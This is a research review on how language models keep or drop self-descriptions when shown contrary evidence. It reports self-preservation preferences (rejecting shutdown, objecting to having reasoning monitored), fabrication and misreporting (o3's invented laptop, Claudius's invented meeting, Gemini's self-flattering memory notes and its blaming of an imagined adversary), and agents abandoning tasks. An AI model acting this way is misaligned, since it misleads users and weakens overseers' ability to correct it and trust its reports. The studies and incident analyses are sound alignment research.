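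*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) found that six older or smaller models were talked out of correct answers sooner when they were asked how confident they were. The researchers had expected the question to make the models harder to persuade.

Newer models still favor an earlier answer when nobody objects. Huang and Zhang put verdicts into the conversation that a model would rarely have given, then asked again. The models returned to their usual view only about half as often as they would have if they had ignored the planted verdict, and even less often when it came with a written rationale. Once a user stated the opposite opinion, though, a rationale for the model's usual verdict protected it by only about 3 points more than the verdict alone did. Filler of the same length, containing a claim of careful thought but no argument, provided much of the same protection.

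On arithmetic problems, the models also differed in what they did before changing an answer. One reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. A written calculation did not always lead to a better outcome, because a planted derivation could keep a model from changing a wrong answer as well as a right one.

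## What happens when a language model is given a fixed account of what it is?

A developer can tell a language model what it is in a system prompt or train it on a description of itself. Either method gives the model a full self-hypothesis, not just an earlier answer to defend. Researchers have measured in some detail how such descriptions change what models say and choose, but have done much less to test whether models keep them when given contrary evidence.

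### A surgeon who never went to medical school

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open models where their expertise came from, using system prompts that cast them as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician. For comparison, Diep also tested the models with an empty system prompt and with one that called them an AI assistant. Every conversation used the same four questions, starting with how the model had acquired its knowledge, and none directly asked whether it was an AI. Another model judged whether each of the 19,200 responses acknowledged being an AI, even indirectly, and it agreed with Diep's labels on 95% of a sample of 177.

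Under the two neutral prompts, models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% and 99.9% of responses. Under the professional personas, they did so in 36.2%. The rate was 60.1% for the financial advisor but 24.0% for the neurosurgeon, and only 3.8% for the neurosurgeon on the first question. One model recounted medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. Model averages ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and model size explained very little of this variation.

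The obvious explanation is that the models were playing a role because someone told them to. Diep's second experiment bears on this because it kept the neurosurgeon but changed the wording of the prompt.

| Neurosurgeon prompt | Responses acknowledging an AI |
|---|---|
| Original | 22.7% |
| Adds "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Adds "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |
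| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |

A model that really believed it was a surgeon would have nothing new to admit when invited to be honest about its nature, and would keep describing its residency. Most of the responses didn't, which fits the role-playing explanation well. The weak effect of the general call to honesty also fits, since an honest surgeon would still claim to be a surgeon, as does the drop when the prompt openly called the persona a role.

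But the phrase "true nature" suggests that the persona is false, so some of the rise may come from models following that hint. A third of the responses still acknowledged nothing. The effect ranged from an 8-point fall in one model to an 89.5-point rise in another. Role-playing therefore explains the average well, but it may be the wrong explanation for some models.

### Gemini as Qwen

A model has fewer reasons to doubt a statement about which model it is than a claim that it once operated on someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes how researchers told Google's Gemini, in a system prompt, that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity. Gemini dropped it when they showed it convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or when they used prompts close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed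 to get around a model's training). Telling Gemini "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, and neither did casting it as a less plausible or fictional character. The researchers think the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself.

If they are right, Gemini was behaving fairly sensibly and wasn't protecting the belief. A model can't look up its own name, and system prompts are usually right about such things, so it is reasonable for the model to accept the statement until good evidence contradicts it, and then to give it up.

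Many models do seem unreliable about their own names. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked sixteen models which model they were, who had developed them and which country the company came from, hiding the questions inside stories, puzzles and pictures. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It was much lower in some newer versions, falling from 74% to 14% between two releases of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suspect that models pick up false identities when developers train them on other models' output.

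When a model is given another model's name, its attitudes can change too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be at the time. The paper acknowledges that, as in Diep's case, the models may only have been playing a requested role.

### What does "I" refer to?

Whether deleting a model's weights ends the model depends on what the model is. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five versions of each of five open models, giving each version a different account of what it is. "I" meant the weights in one version, the process running at that moment in another, and the model family, the goal or the model's preferences in the other three. Each version learned from 1,200 short exchanges about what the model is, what would count as the same individual and when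 that individual would end. A separate model checked that the exchanges neither stated nor implied any wish, intention or value judgment.

Hao and Ho then described a maintainer's plan to end one of these five things without harming the model's work, and asked the model to approve or reject the plan. They also asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere would be the model itself, and whether the model would approve of being shut down and replaced. The table gives averages over the five models.

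| "I" refers to | Change in rejecting the plan to end it | Says an identical copy is itself | Approves replacement by that copy | Approves replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% |
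| Preferences | +24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% |

Versions that identified with their weights mostly accepted a shutdown if the same weights survived elsewhere, while versions that identified with the running process rejected it. They were applying their definition of themselves to cases that the training hadn't covered. When a plan would end something that a version didn't identify with, its rejection rate fell more often than it rose, so the models hadn't just become harder to change.

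Training on the four definitions that allow for several copies at once also made models more likely to approve copies of themselves. These models approved a pointless extra copy 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% for untrained models and 24% for models trained to identify with the running process.

Descriptions without any preferences in them changed what models chose, perhaps because the models already had relevant preferences. One version was trained on a description in which it ends when its weights no longer exist anywhere. If the original model already leaned against approving its own end, as it might after training on so much human writing, the description only had to specify which event counted as its end. Hao and Ho's results come from forced choices in imaginary situations, with one training run per version.

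A definition is also hard to refute. No observation would show a model that it is not its weights, so these experiments couldn't have revealed whether the models protect their self-descriptions from evidence.

Claims to be conscious are nearly as hard to check. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that claimed consciousness. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarizes the results: the models then expressed preferences that were not in the training text. They objected to having their reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about shutdown, asked for lasting memory and more autonomy, and said they deserved moral consideration. They still cooperated on practical tasks. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models. People who write about conscious beings usually give them a wish to go on living, so a model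 trained to claim consciousness may express such preferences by association.

Ishikawa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make five small models talk as if they had feelings, intentions and a self, and trained matching models in the opposite direction. The more human-like models were less likely to flatter when questions invited it, but answered less truthfully on a test of common misconceptions.

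### Trained to feel incapable

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. In each version of the training, all the reactions came from one belief about the self, such as being capable or incapable. The reactions almost never named the belief, but after training, the models chose the reply matching it 14 to 24 percentage points more often on parts of a questionnaire that the training hadn't covered.

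The belief also affected unrelated tasks. The "incapable" and "capable" versions did about equally well when they had to answer factual questions. When they could say "I don't know", the incapable versions said so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. They were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong.

A model with a low opinion of its abilities avoids some of the evidence against that opinion, like the forecaster who never works without her data feed. Each time the model declines a question it could have answered, it misses a chance to add a success to its record.

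Wu and colleagues also tested how much the belief was specific to the model itself by presenting the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam. Llama 3.1 8B's answers still shifted by 16.5 points, compared with 22.0 when the sentences were the model's own replies. Within each form of training, judgments about the model, Sam and a person who had never appeared in the data changed by similar amounts. This suggests that much of what the models learned was a gloomier or rosier view of everyone.

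Wu and colleagues didn't test how the models would respond to contrary evidence. Their questionnaire does include situations in which something counts against the belief, and in those the models chose the matching reply 8 to 19 points more often after training. But the researchers left these items out of the main analysis because some training examples resembled them. Favoring one of six prepared replies is also quite different from keeping or giving up a belief when faced with real results.

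### How deep do the descriptions go?

If a model's description of itself expresses a settled belief, it shouldn't depend much on how the model is asked. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested this on a small version of OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training stages. The finished model said no 23 times out of 25 when asked "Are you conscious?", but yes 19 times out of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25, with jogs through the park and walks by the river.

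Šekrst then looked for the source of the denials. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to OLMo's pretraining data, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. The resulting self-description depends heavily on the conversation format. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of responses in which the model called itself an AI dropped from 33.8% to 5.2%.

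The trained denials of consciousness are no better as evidence than the trained claims of consciousness from Chua's models. The denials also disappear when someone asks for a diary entry, so the belief isn't well protected. Šekrst grants that a leading commercial model, with much more training in one persona, might be steadier.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a model's predictions about itself were a worse guide to its behavior than the average of other models' predictions about themselves, with scores of 0.24 and 0.35. One would expect this if models mostly describe a generic AI. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 traits and also found a gap between how models described themselves and how they behaved. For example, models that described themselves as precise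 still made things up.

A model's reports about its present state can be just as unreliable. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task without telling them it was impossible. The models had to rate their discomfort from 1 to 7 at every step. They could also call a tool that did nothing but was described as clearing accumulated strain and returning the model to a neutral state. After using it, they rated their discomfort 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was still impossible. A neutral status check had less effect in all four models. In two of them, telling the model to ignore language like that in the first tool's description didn't remove the effect.

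Szeider offers two interpretations. Either nothing changed inside the models and they wrote what fitted the story, or the description changed their internal state, much as a sugar pill can relieve pain, and the lower ratings were accurate. Another, more ordinary explanation may be that every version of the fake tool reported that the model's state had been reset, and a model with no better information about its own state might reasonably believe the report. In all three cases, a label changed the self-reports very easily.

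### The missing experiment

These studies show that a self-description shapes a model's answers, but they barely test whether the model keeps that description when shown evidence against it. The Gemini experiment comes close to such a test, and a few others include other parts of one.

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues put models in control of a simulated body whose color they could see only in a mirror. The model had to find the cube that matched its body's color. Without any misleading information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in about 90% of runs and Ministral 3 14B in about 10%. In another condition, the researchers gave the model a false statement about its color, which the mirror contradicted.

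A model told that it is red, and then shown a blue body, could keep believing this by deciding that the body belongs to another agent. But weaker models often mistook their reflection for another agent anyway, so the same mistake can come from poor perception rather than an effort to protect the belief. Ziliotto and colleagues also found that models often gave coherent first-person explanations even when the evidence was missing or misleading, so a model's explanation alone is a poor guide to what it relied on.

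*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tracks models' confidence in their own ability as they succeed and fail. This is the right kind of evidence, but it concerns confidence the models already have rather than a false belief someone has installed.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports the clearest excuses. Models with a planted false belief about what a user had asked for usually kept it even after seeing the real request. They sometimes protected the belief with an auxiliary hypothesis, supposing that the user was confused or had changed their mind. But the belief was about the model's immediate situation, so these results don't show whether a model would defend a claim about its nature or ability in the same way.

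A fuller experiment would start with a false claim that anyone can check, such as "I solve 95% of these puzzles" for a model that solves 60%. Researchers would train the claim into the model with invented documents, since Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs about the world held up much better under argument when they came from training than from a prompt. They would train the same claim about a different model into a second copy of the original model. The copies have to be separate because the Sam experiment suggests that a belief about one subject can spread to another.

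The researchers would first ask each copy how likely it is that the claim is true and how likely it is that the marker is sound. Each copy would then see a record of ten marked puzzles. Suppose a copy answers 90% and 80%, and considers 60% the only alternative to 95%. Suppose also that a broken marker awards "right" and "wrong" at random. If the copy treats the truth of the claim and the soundness of the marker as independent, Bayes' rule gives the following.

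| Puzzles marked right | Claim is true | Marker is sound | Claim is true, once a check clears the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 7 of 10 | 59% | 51% | 30% |
| 5 of 10 | 68% | 25% | 0.3% |

A rational copy should be more confident in the claim after five right answers than after seven. A 95% solver would almost never score only five, so either the claim is false or the marker is broken. A score of five is about as likely from a 60% solver (20%) as from a broken marker (25%), but the copy initially gave a 10% chance to being a 60% solver and a 20% chance to the marker being broken, so it mostly blames the marker. A score of seven is almost twice as likely from a 60% solver as from a broken marker, so it counts more against the claim. Someone who tracked only the copy's confidence in the claim might mistake this pattern for stubbornness. But as the last column shows,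 a rational copy that has seen five right answers should all but abandon the claim when it learns that the marker was sound. A copy that stays near 68% is keeping its belief in some other way, and its written answer may show whether it has found a new excuse or simply repeated itself.

To judge a new excuse, the researchers would also need to know how probable it seemed beforehand. Asking a person in advance would suggest the excuse to them, but researchers can ask a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the record.

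They would also need to distinguish belief from role-playing. One way is to let the model choose between its own answer and an outside solver's, and make something in the task depend on the choice. Another is to add Diep's sentence about answering honestly and see whether the claim disappears. A third copy, prompted only to act like an excellent puzzle solver, would show how much of the behavior role-playing can produce.

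The comparison between the two trained copies matters most. If both hold their claims equally firmly, the training has made a belief hard to shift, whether or not it is about the model. The results would suggest that a model treats itself as special only if the claim about itself is held more firmly. Even then, the marked record must have the same format and apparent source in both cases, since models respond differently to identical text depending on where it seems to come from.

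A model might also try the puzzles in its reasoning and discover its real success rate, which it can't do for the other model. That would make the claim about itself easier to give up, and could hide a tendency to protect that claim. The researchers would have to prevent this or give the model equally good samples of the other model's work.

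## What have models in use done when shown they were wrong about themselves?

Nobody has run that experiment, but users and testers sometimes tell a model that it is wrong about itself, and a few have published the reply. These incidents have no control group, and most consist of a single conversation. They are useful because the models generated the excuses themselves.

### A laptop and a blue blazer

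In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, yet it claimed to have run some. When testers challenged it, the model added details instead of retracting the claim. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have used its own laptop.

"I ran the code" is a self-hypothesis about a past action, and the claim about the laptop is an auxiliary hypothesis that protects it. A model that can't run code inside the chat could still have run it on its own computer outside the chat. By Gershman's standard this is a bad ad hoc hypothesis, because it removes the conflict completely but has a prior probability of practically zero. o3 may not have believed any of this. People who write about code often mention running it on their own machines, and the model may just have imitated them.

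Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a longer episode. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the safety evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the shopkeeper Claudius. Its system prompt told it that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it.

On March 31, 2025, Claudius reported discussing restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products in a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send several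 emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to the real staff and went back to running the shop.

Claudius gave up the belief "I am human", but the invented meeting protected something closer to the forecaster's "I am reliable". If someone had tampered with Claudius, its strange behavior wouldn't show that it made things up by itself. The idea of a prank wasn't absurd, given the date and the attempts by Anthropic's employees from the start to make Claudius misbehave, but Claudius invented the only evidence for it. A researcher who recorded only whether Claudius still called itself human would count this as a successful correction, even though Claudius had replaced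 one false account of itself with another.

Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off or how Claudius recovered. Parts of the setup had misled Claudius: its instructions described email, but it was writing on Slack. The system prompt also gave it a "home office", which suggests a person. But the prompt called it a digital agent, whereas Diep's models invented medical careers under a prompt that called them surgeons. Anthropic writes that Claudius "seemed to snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human". If it was roleplaying, it may not have believed it had a body.

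Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models, better tools and revised instructions. It describes many new mishaps, including an illegal plan to trade onion futures, but no second identity crisis. Because so much changed at once, the report doesn't show what prevented another crisis, or whether one had become less likely.

### "It is still 2024"

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that it was still 2024, the last year in its pretraining data. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results. Gemini accused him of trying to trick it and cited supposed signs that the material was AI-generated. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once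 he turned it on, Gemini checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologized.

A model without tools has some reason to doubt what it is shown, since users do try to fool models and anyone can paste a made-up article into a chat. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to its still being 2024, and a user is 50 times as likely to produce articles saying it is 2025 if that is true as if it isn't. The articles lower the odds of 2024 from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so 2024 is still more likely. If the model then runs a search, which the user can't easily fake, the results might favor 2025 by another factor of 1,000, lowering the probability of 2024 to about 0.2%. On these numbers, Gemini was right to keep believing it was 2024 after seeing the articles and to change its mind after the search.

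The 99% starting probability for 2024 is hard to justify, because companies release models months after the training data ends and people go on using them long after that. A model that took this into account would estimate that the current date is later than anything in its training data. If Gemini had started by giving 2024 a 10% chance, the articles alone would have lowered it to 0.2%.

Besides expressing doubt, Gemini claimed to see signs of fabrication in genuine material. Like Claudius, it gave false evidence for its excuse.

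Search results don't always correct a model's mistaken belief about the date. *Gemini’s Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro, in its reasoning, took current search results for satire, a simulation or a test. When a user asked about an event involving the vice president, Gemini noted that its prompt gave the date, correctly, as February 12, 2026, and counted this as further evidence that someone was testing it. No search result can refute this auxiliary hypothesis, because a tester could have made up any of them.

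Gemini still gave a reasonable answer nearly every time because it answered as if the scenario were real. Someone who saw only its answers would think it had accepted the date. It may also have apologized to Karpathy without actually accepting the date.

Karpathy's exchange spread because it was funny. Few people would post a conversation in which a model accepted the date at once, so we can't infer from this one how often models refuse to. Transluce's 71 transcripts don't give a rate for ordinary use either, because they come from testers who were looking for false claims. Measuring how common this behavior is requires asking a model the same question many times under fixed conditions.

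### Where the disbelief comes from

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) tested whether models would doubt the current date, then looked for the cause in their training. It focuses on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, often written by another model, to a set of prompts. The test used 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026, and a separate model checked whether the reply, or the reasoning before it, expressed doubt that it was really 2026.

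Gemini 3 Flash showed this doubt about the date after its usual fine-tuning, but the open model Olmo 3 did not. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, changing only which model had written the responses. The trained model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them. The doubt largely disappeared when they used the responses from Olmo's own training, which came from two Chinese models. Responses from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also did not reproduce it.

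Gemini 3 Flash had the same pretraining in every run but doubted the date in only some of them, so training text that ends in an earlier year isn't enough by itself to cause the disbelief.

The researchers then picked out the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and tried different combinations.

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Date disbelief |
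|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | Largely absent |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Largely absent |
| Left out | Gemini's | Present, almost unchanged |

Deleting the 734 examples that mention dates (the last row) had almost no effect, though a developer who wanted to remove the trait would probably try that first. The other 9,266 Gemini responses were enough to produce the disbelief, even though they apparently didn't mention dates at all. When the researchers kept those responses but replaced the 734 instead of deleting them, which gave the model examples of the alternative belief, the disbelief went away.

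Google DeepMind doesn't know what in the remaining responses leads the model to doubt the date. Training on them may make the model adopt a Gemini-like character, with doubting the date as part of that character. But the researchers also tracked two other Gemini traits, blackmail in a contrived scenario and expressions of distress, and each depended on the training data in a different way. This is evidence against the idea that the model picks up all these traits together by adopting a single character.

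The companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, compares released Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two groups scored similarly on most safety tests, so reinforcement learning seems to contribute little to such traits in Gemini, although it did produce the rationalizing in Howe and Carroll's models. Date disbelief may not be unique to Gemini. A reader's comment on Google DeepMind's filtering post describes a quick test in which two Gemma models showed not much more of it than a Qwen model did.

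### The hostile adversary

In AI Digest's AI Village, models from several companies work for months with their own computers, a shared chat, and notes they can read later. By June 2026 one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was blaming its failures on a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system", and it had written a manifesto containing what it called irrefutable proof. *Saving Gemini*, by the project's staff, attributes the failures mostly to Gemini's own misclicks.

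Gemini was doing what the forecaster does when she blames her feed. If Gemini was operating the computer correctly, the computer should have responded as long as nobody was interfering with it. Some of the blame may have been fair, because the staff had needed to fix Gemini's computer once before, but a faulty computer is far more probable than an enemy interfering with it.

AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary that a Claude model wrote from the project's records, counts 58 reports of hostile attacks in the week before the staff stepped in on June 22 and asked the other agents to help. Gemini had been treating failures as attacks. It began by searching the web for a firewall tool, and when the search worked, it concluded that it had slipped past the adversary's keyword filter.

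The other agents persuaded Gemini to run two ordinary commands, one that fetches a web page and one that simulates installing a program. Both worked. Gemini wrote that the results conclusively disproved its "network blockade hypothesis" and formally retracted its belief in the adversary. By AI Village's count, this took nine minutes.

The commands were a good test, but about fifteen agents had joined the chat, and several had just told Gemini that it was wrong. Models often back down when someone objects without giving evidence, so we can't tell how much of the retraction was due to the test.

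The project's records differ on how long Gemini's correction lasted. AI Village's staff found the full correction in Gemini's memory a week later, but added that for Gemini "everything is now a bug". AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that another Claude model wrote in November 2026, says the retraction didn't hold for long. Both could be true if the correction stayed in memory while the habit returned. Blaming bugs is at least more reasonable than blaming an enemy, because bugs are common, but it doesn't change Gemini's belief that it clicks correctly.

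The profile lists several milder cases from the second half of 2026:

- Gemini announced that an "unauthorized" fake serial had appeared, then retracted this because the serial was its own work.
- Twice it thought that all its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread the output of a command that lists them.
- It reported that the search and filters on a website were "completely broken", then conceded that its method of testing was flawed.
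- It acted on an order to publish that was meant for someone else, and admitted the error after reading the logs.

The profile concludes that Gemini blames its tools before checking and retracts only when shown logs. If so, its belief in its own competence responds to evidence within a single case but not across cases, since dozens of retractions haven't made it slower to blame the tools. A Bayesian reasoner with that record would by now suspect its own mistake before suspecting the tools.

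*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, 2026) describes an earlier case of the same behavior. Kozobarich and Horwitz are outside observers who have watched the project for many hours, and they call their account far from rigorous. After the project's director told the agents that their bugs were mainly user error, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded in its memory that all the faults it had named and catalogued were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes", but it still wrote the manifesto.

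Its successor in the village, Gemini 3 Pro, sensibly asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs instead of taking the director's word for it, and the volunteer couldn't. But Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had debunked the bugs itself through careful testing, and didn't mention the director. Like Claudius, it replaced a false claim about the world with a flattering claim about itself. An agent that writes its own memory can do this more thoroughly than the forecaster can, because its notes may be the only record of the event it ever consults.

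Kozobarich and Horwitz describe Claude models that stopped attempting tasks because the Geminis had convinced them that the platform was broken. Each agent could then cite the others' agreement as evidence, although they were all repeating the same few reports.

### Training a model to confess

Most of these corrections needed someone else to notice the mistake. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to get a model to report its own failures. After the model answers a user, it receives a further message requesting a confession, in which it must list the instructions its answer should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about.

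OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession in addition to its main answer. A separate grader scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them, then admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong.

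Across a set of tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all responses, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model would have hidden or missed about one violation in 18 if it misbehaved in 80% of responses, but more than one in five if it misbehaved in only 20%.

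In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions, so that the trained model could fool it. As expected, the answers got worse while their scores went up, but the confessions got more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that gets past a grader. This might not hold for a model that is better at inventing stories, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

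When the model failed to confess, it was almost always because it was confused about the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training removes a reason to hide a failure, but it can't make a model report a failure that it attributes to something else. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a confession after a misclick, it might have sincerely reported another attack instead of its own mistake.

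A confession could still help to interpret a case like o3's. If the model admitted, when doing so carried no penalty, that it had no laptop and had run no code, it probably knew that what it told the user was false. If it kept describing the laptop, that would be some evidence that it was mistaken about itself, though the training to confess might also have failed.

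## Can it be right to hold firm against evidence about oneself?

A model should resist when a user wrongly tells it that it is human or that another company made it. Claudius and Gemini's resistance looks foolish because they were wrong about themselves. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over when a believer may resist contrary evidence. Much of the argument goes back to a puzzle in which knowing something seems to entitle a person to ignore the evidence against it.

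### If I know it, why listen?

The philosopher Saul Kripke presented the puzzle in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version the next year. Suppose I know that my car is in the parking lot. Any evidence that it isn't there points to something false, so that evidence is misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know where my car is, I can disregard anyone who tells me it's somewhere else. By the same argument, if the forecaster knows that she is reliable, she can disregard every miss.

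The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains Harman's answer that new evidence can change what I know. Today I know where my car is, so I know that any report that it is missing would be misleading. When such a report arrives, I may stop knowing where the car is, and then I no longer know that the report is misleading.

Suppose, for example, that I am 99% sure the car is still there. My colleague Doug would report seeing it towed 90% of the time if it had gone, and 0.1% of the time if it hadn't. The claim "either Doug won't report a tow, or his report will be misleading" is false only if the car has gone and Doug reports it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. I should therefore be 99.1% sure of the claim. If Doug then reports a tow, the probability that the car is still there falls to about 10%, and so does the probability that his report is misleading.

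The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this junk knowledge. I can know that if Doug reports a tow, he'll be wrong, but I can't use that knowledge, because I would lose it if I learned that he had reported one. Kripke's argument works fully only for a belief with probability 1, which is dogmatic in the sense used in this report.

One gap in Harman's answer is that a quick-thinking dogmatist can avoid evidence before it weakens the belief. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, repeats a story from C. S. Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent does best on average by collecting and using evidence when doing so has almost no downside. Bob Beddor argues from this that nobody can rationally plan to avoid counterevidence. But the argument doesn't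 apply when looking at the evidence has a large downside, and an agent that fears being ruined by its first deviation thinks the downside is very large.

Harman's answer also has a gap when the evidence is weak. Twenty heads in a row may not be enough to stop me knowing that a coin is fair, so his answer doesn't explain why I shouldn't ignore them. This is less of a problem for a Bayesian, because evidence too weak to overturn a belief still lowers its probability a little, and the small reductions add up.

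Sharon and Spectre's more basic objection, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, is that even if Harman is right about what happens when the evidence arrives, he still allows me to know beforehand that all of it will be misleading. They find it implausible that I could learn so much about future evidence just by knowing where I parked. They think the puzzle counts against the principle that we know whatever we correctly deduce from what we know. Borges (2015) describes Kripke's own target as the view that knowing something requires ruling out every possibility that conflicts with it, and none of these philosophers defends the dogmatist.

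### Looking harder at bad news

Most people don't ignore evidence against their beliefs. Participants in the 1979 death penalty experiment examined the study that contradicted their view more closely than the one that supported it, and many of the faults they found were real. Kelly asks whether this selective scrutiny is any better than dogmatism.

He compares two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato. Both doubt that people have immortal souls, and both hear Socrates argue that they do. The first Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. The second suspects a mistake for the same reason, but he looks for it and finds a word that changes its meaning halfway through. His earlier belief led him to look, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw he found, which would count just as much if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

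Kelly makes a similar point about explanations. How far a result supports a hypothesis depends on which rival hypotheses one has thought of, and people think of more rivals when they dislike the result. The forecaster who tries to explain each miss may well find good explanations that someone less interested would never have considered, and she is then entitled to use them. In MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?*, Dorst describes such selective scrutiny as one way reasonable people's views can predictably diverge.

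One of Kelly's tests distinguishes selective scrutiny from dogmatism. If a person with no opinion consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree, the order in which she consults them shouldn't determine what she believes afterward. Kripke's dogmatist fails this test because he sides with whichever authority he consults first. A selective scrutinizer's beliefs can also depend on the order, but Kelly excuses her because she has thought of different hypotheses in each case, so her total evidence, broadly understood, is different.

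This excuse holds only until she realizes that she looks harder at bad news, because she then knows that her evidence is skewed and in which direction. Kelly compares this to relying on someone who passes on only the unflattering stories about a man named Leopold. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you learn that the flattering stories were left out, but not to hold that opinion exactly as before once you know.

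Suppose the forecaster was right on 70 days out of 100. She checks the 30 misses and finds that the feed was faulty on 12 of those days. Excluding them, she was right on 70 days out of 88, or 80%. She then checks the 70 days when she was right and finds that the feed was faulty on 28 of them. Excluding those too, she was right on 42 days out of 60, or 70%. Checking only the misses had made her estimate of her own skill ten points too high, even though every fault she found was real.

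### What if I'm usually wrong?

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish two kinds of bad news about one's own judgment. One may learn that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth very well, or anti-reliable, meaning it tends to get things wrong. They argue that the two call for very different responses.

Suppose the forecaster learns that whichever way she leans about rain, the opposite happens 80% of the time. Tonight she thinks there is a 90% chance of rain. If she accepts her record, the chance is only 20%. But now she leans toward a dry day, and if the record applies to that opinion as well, the chance of rain is 80%. Each correction gives her a reason to make another. Only an opinion of 50% is stable, because then she isn't leaning either way and the record doesn't apply.

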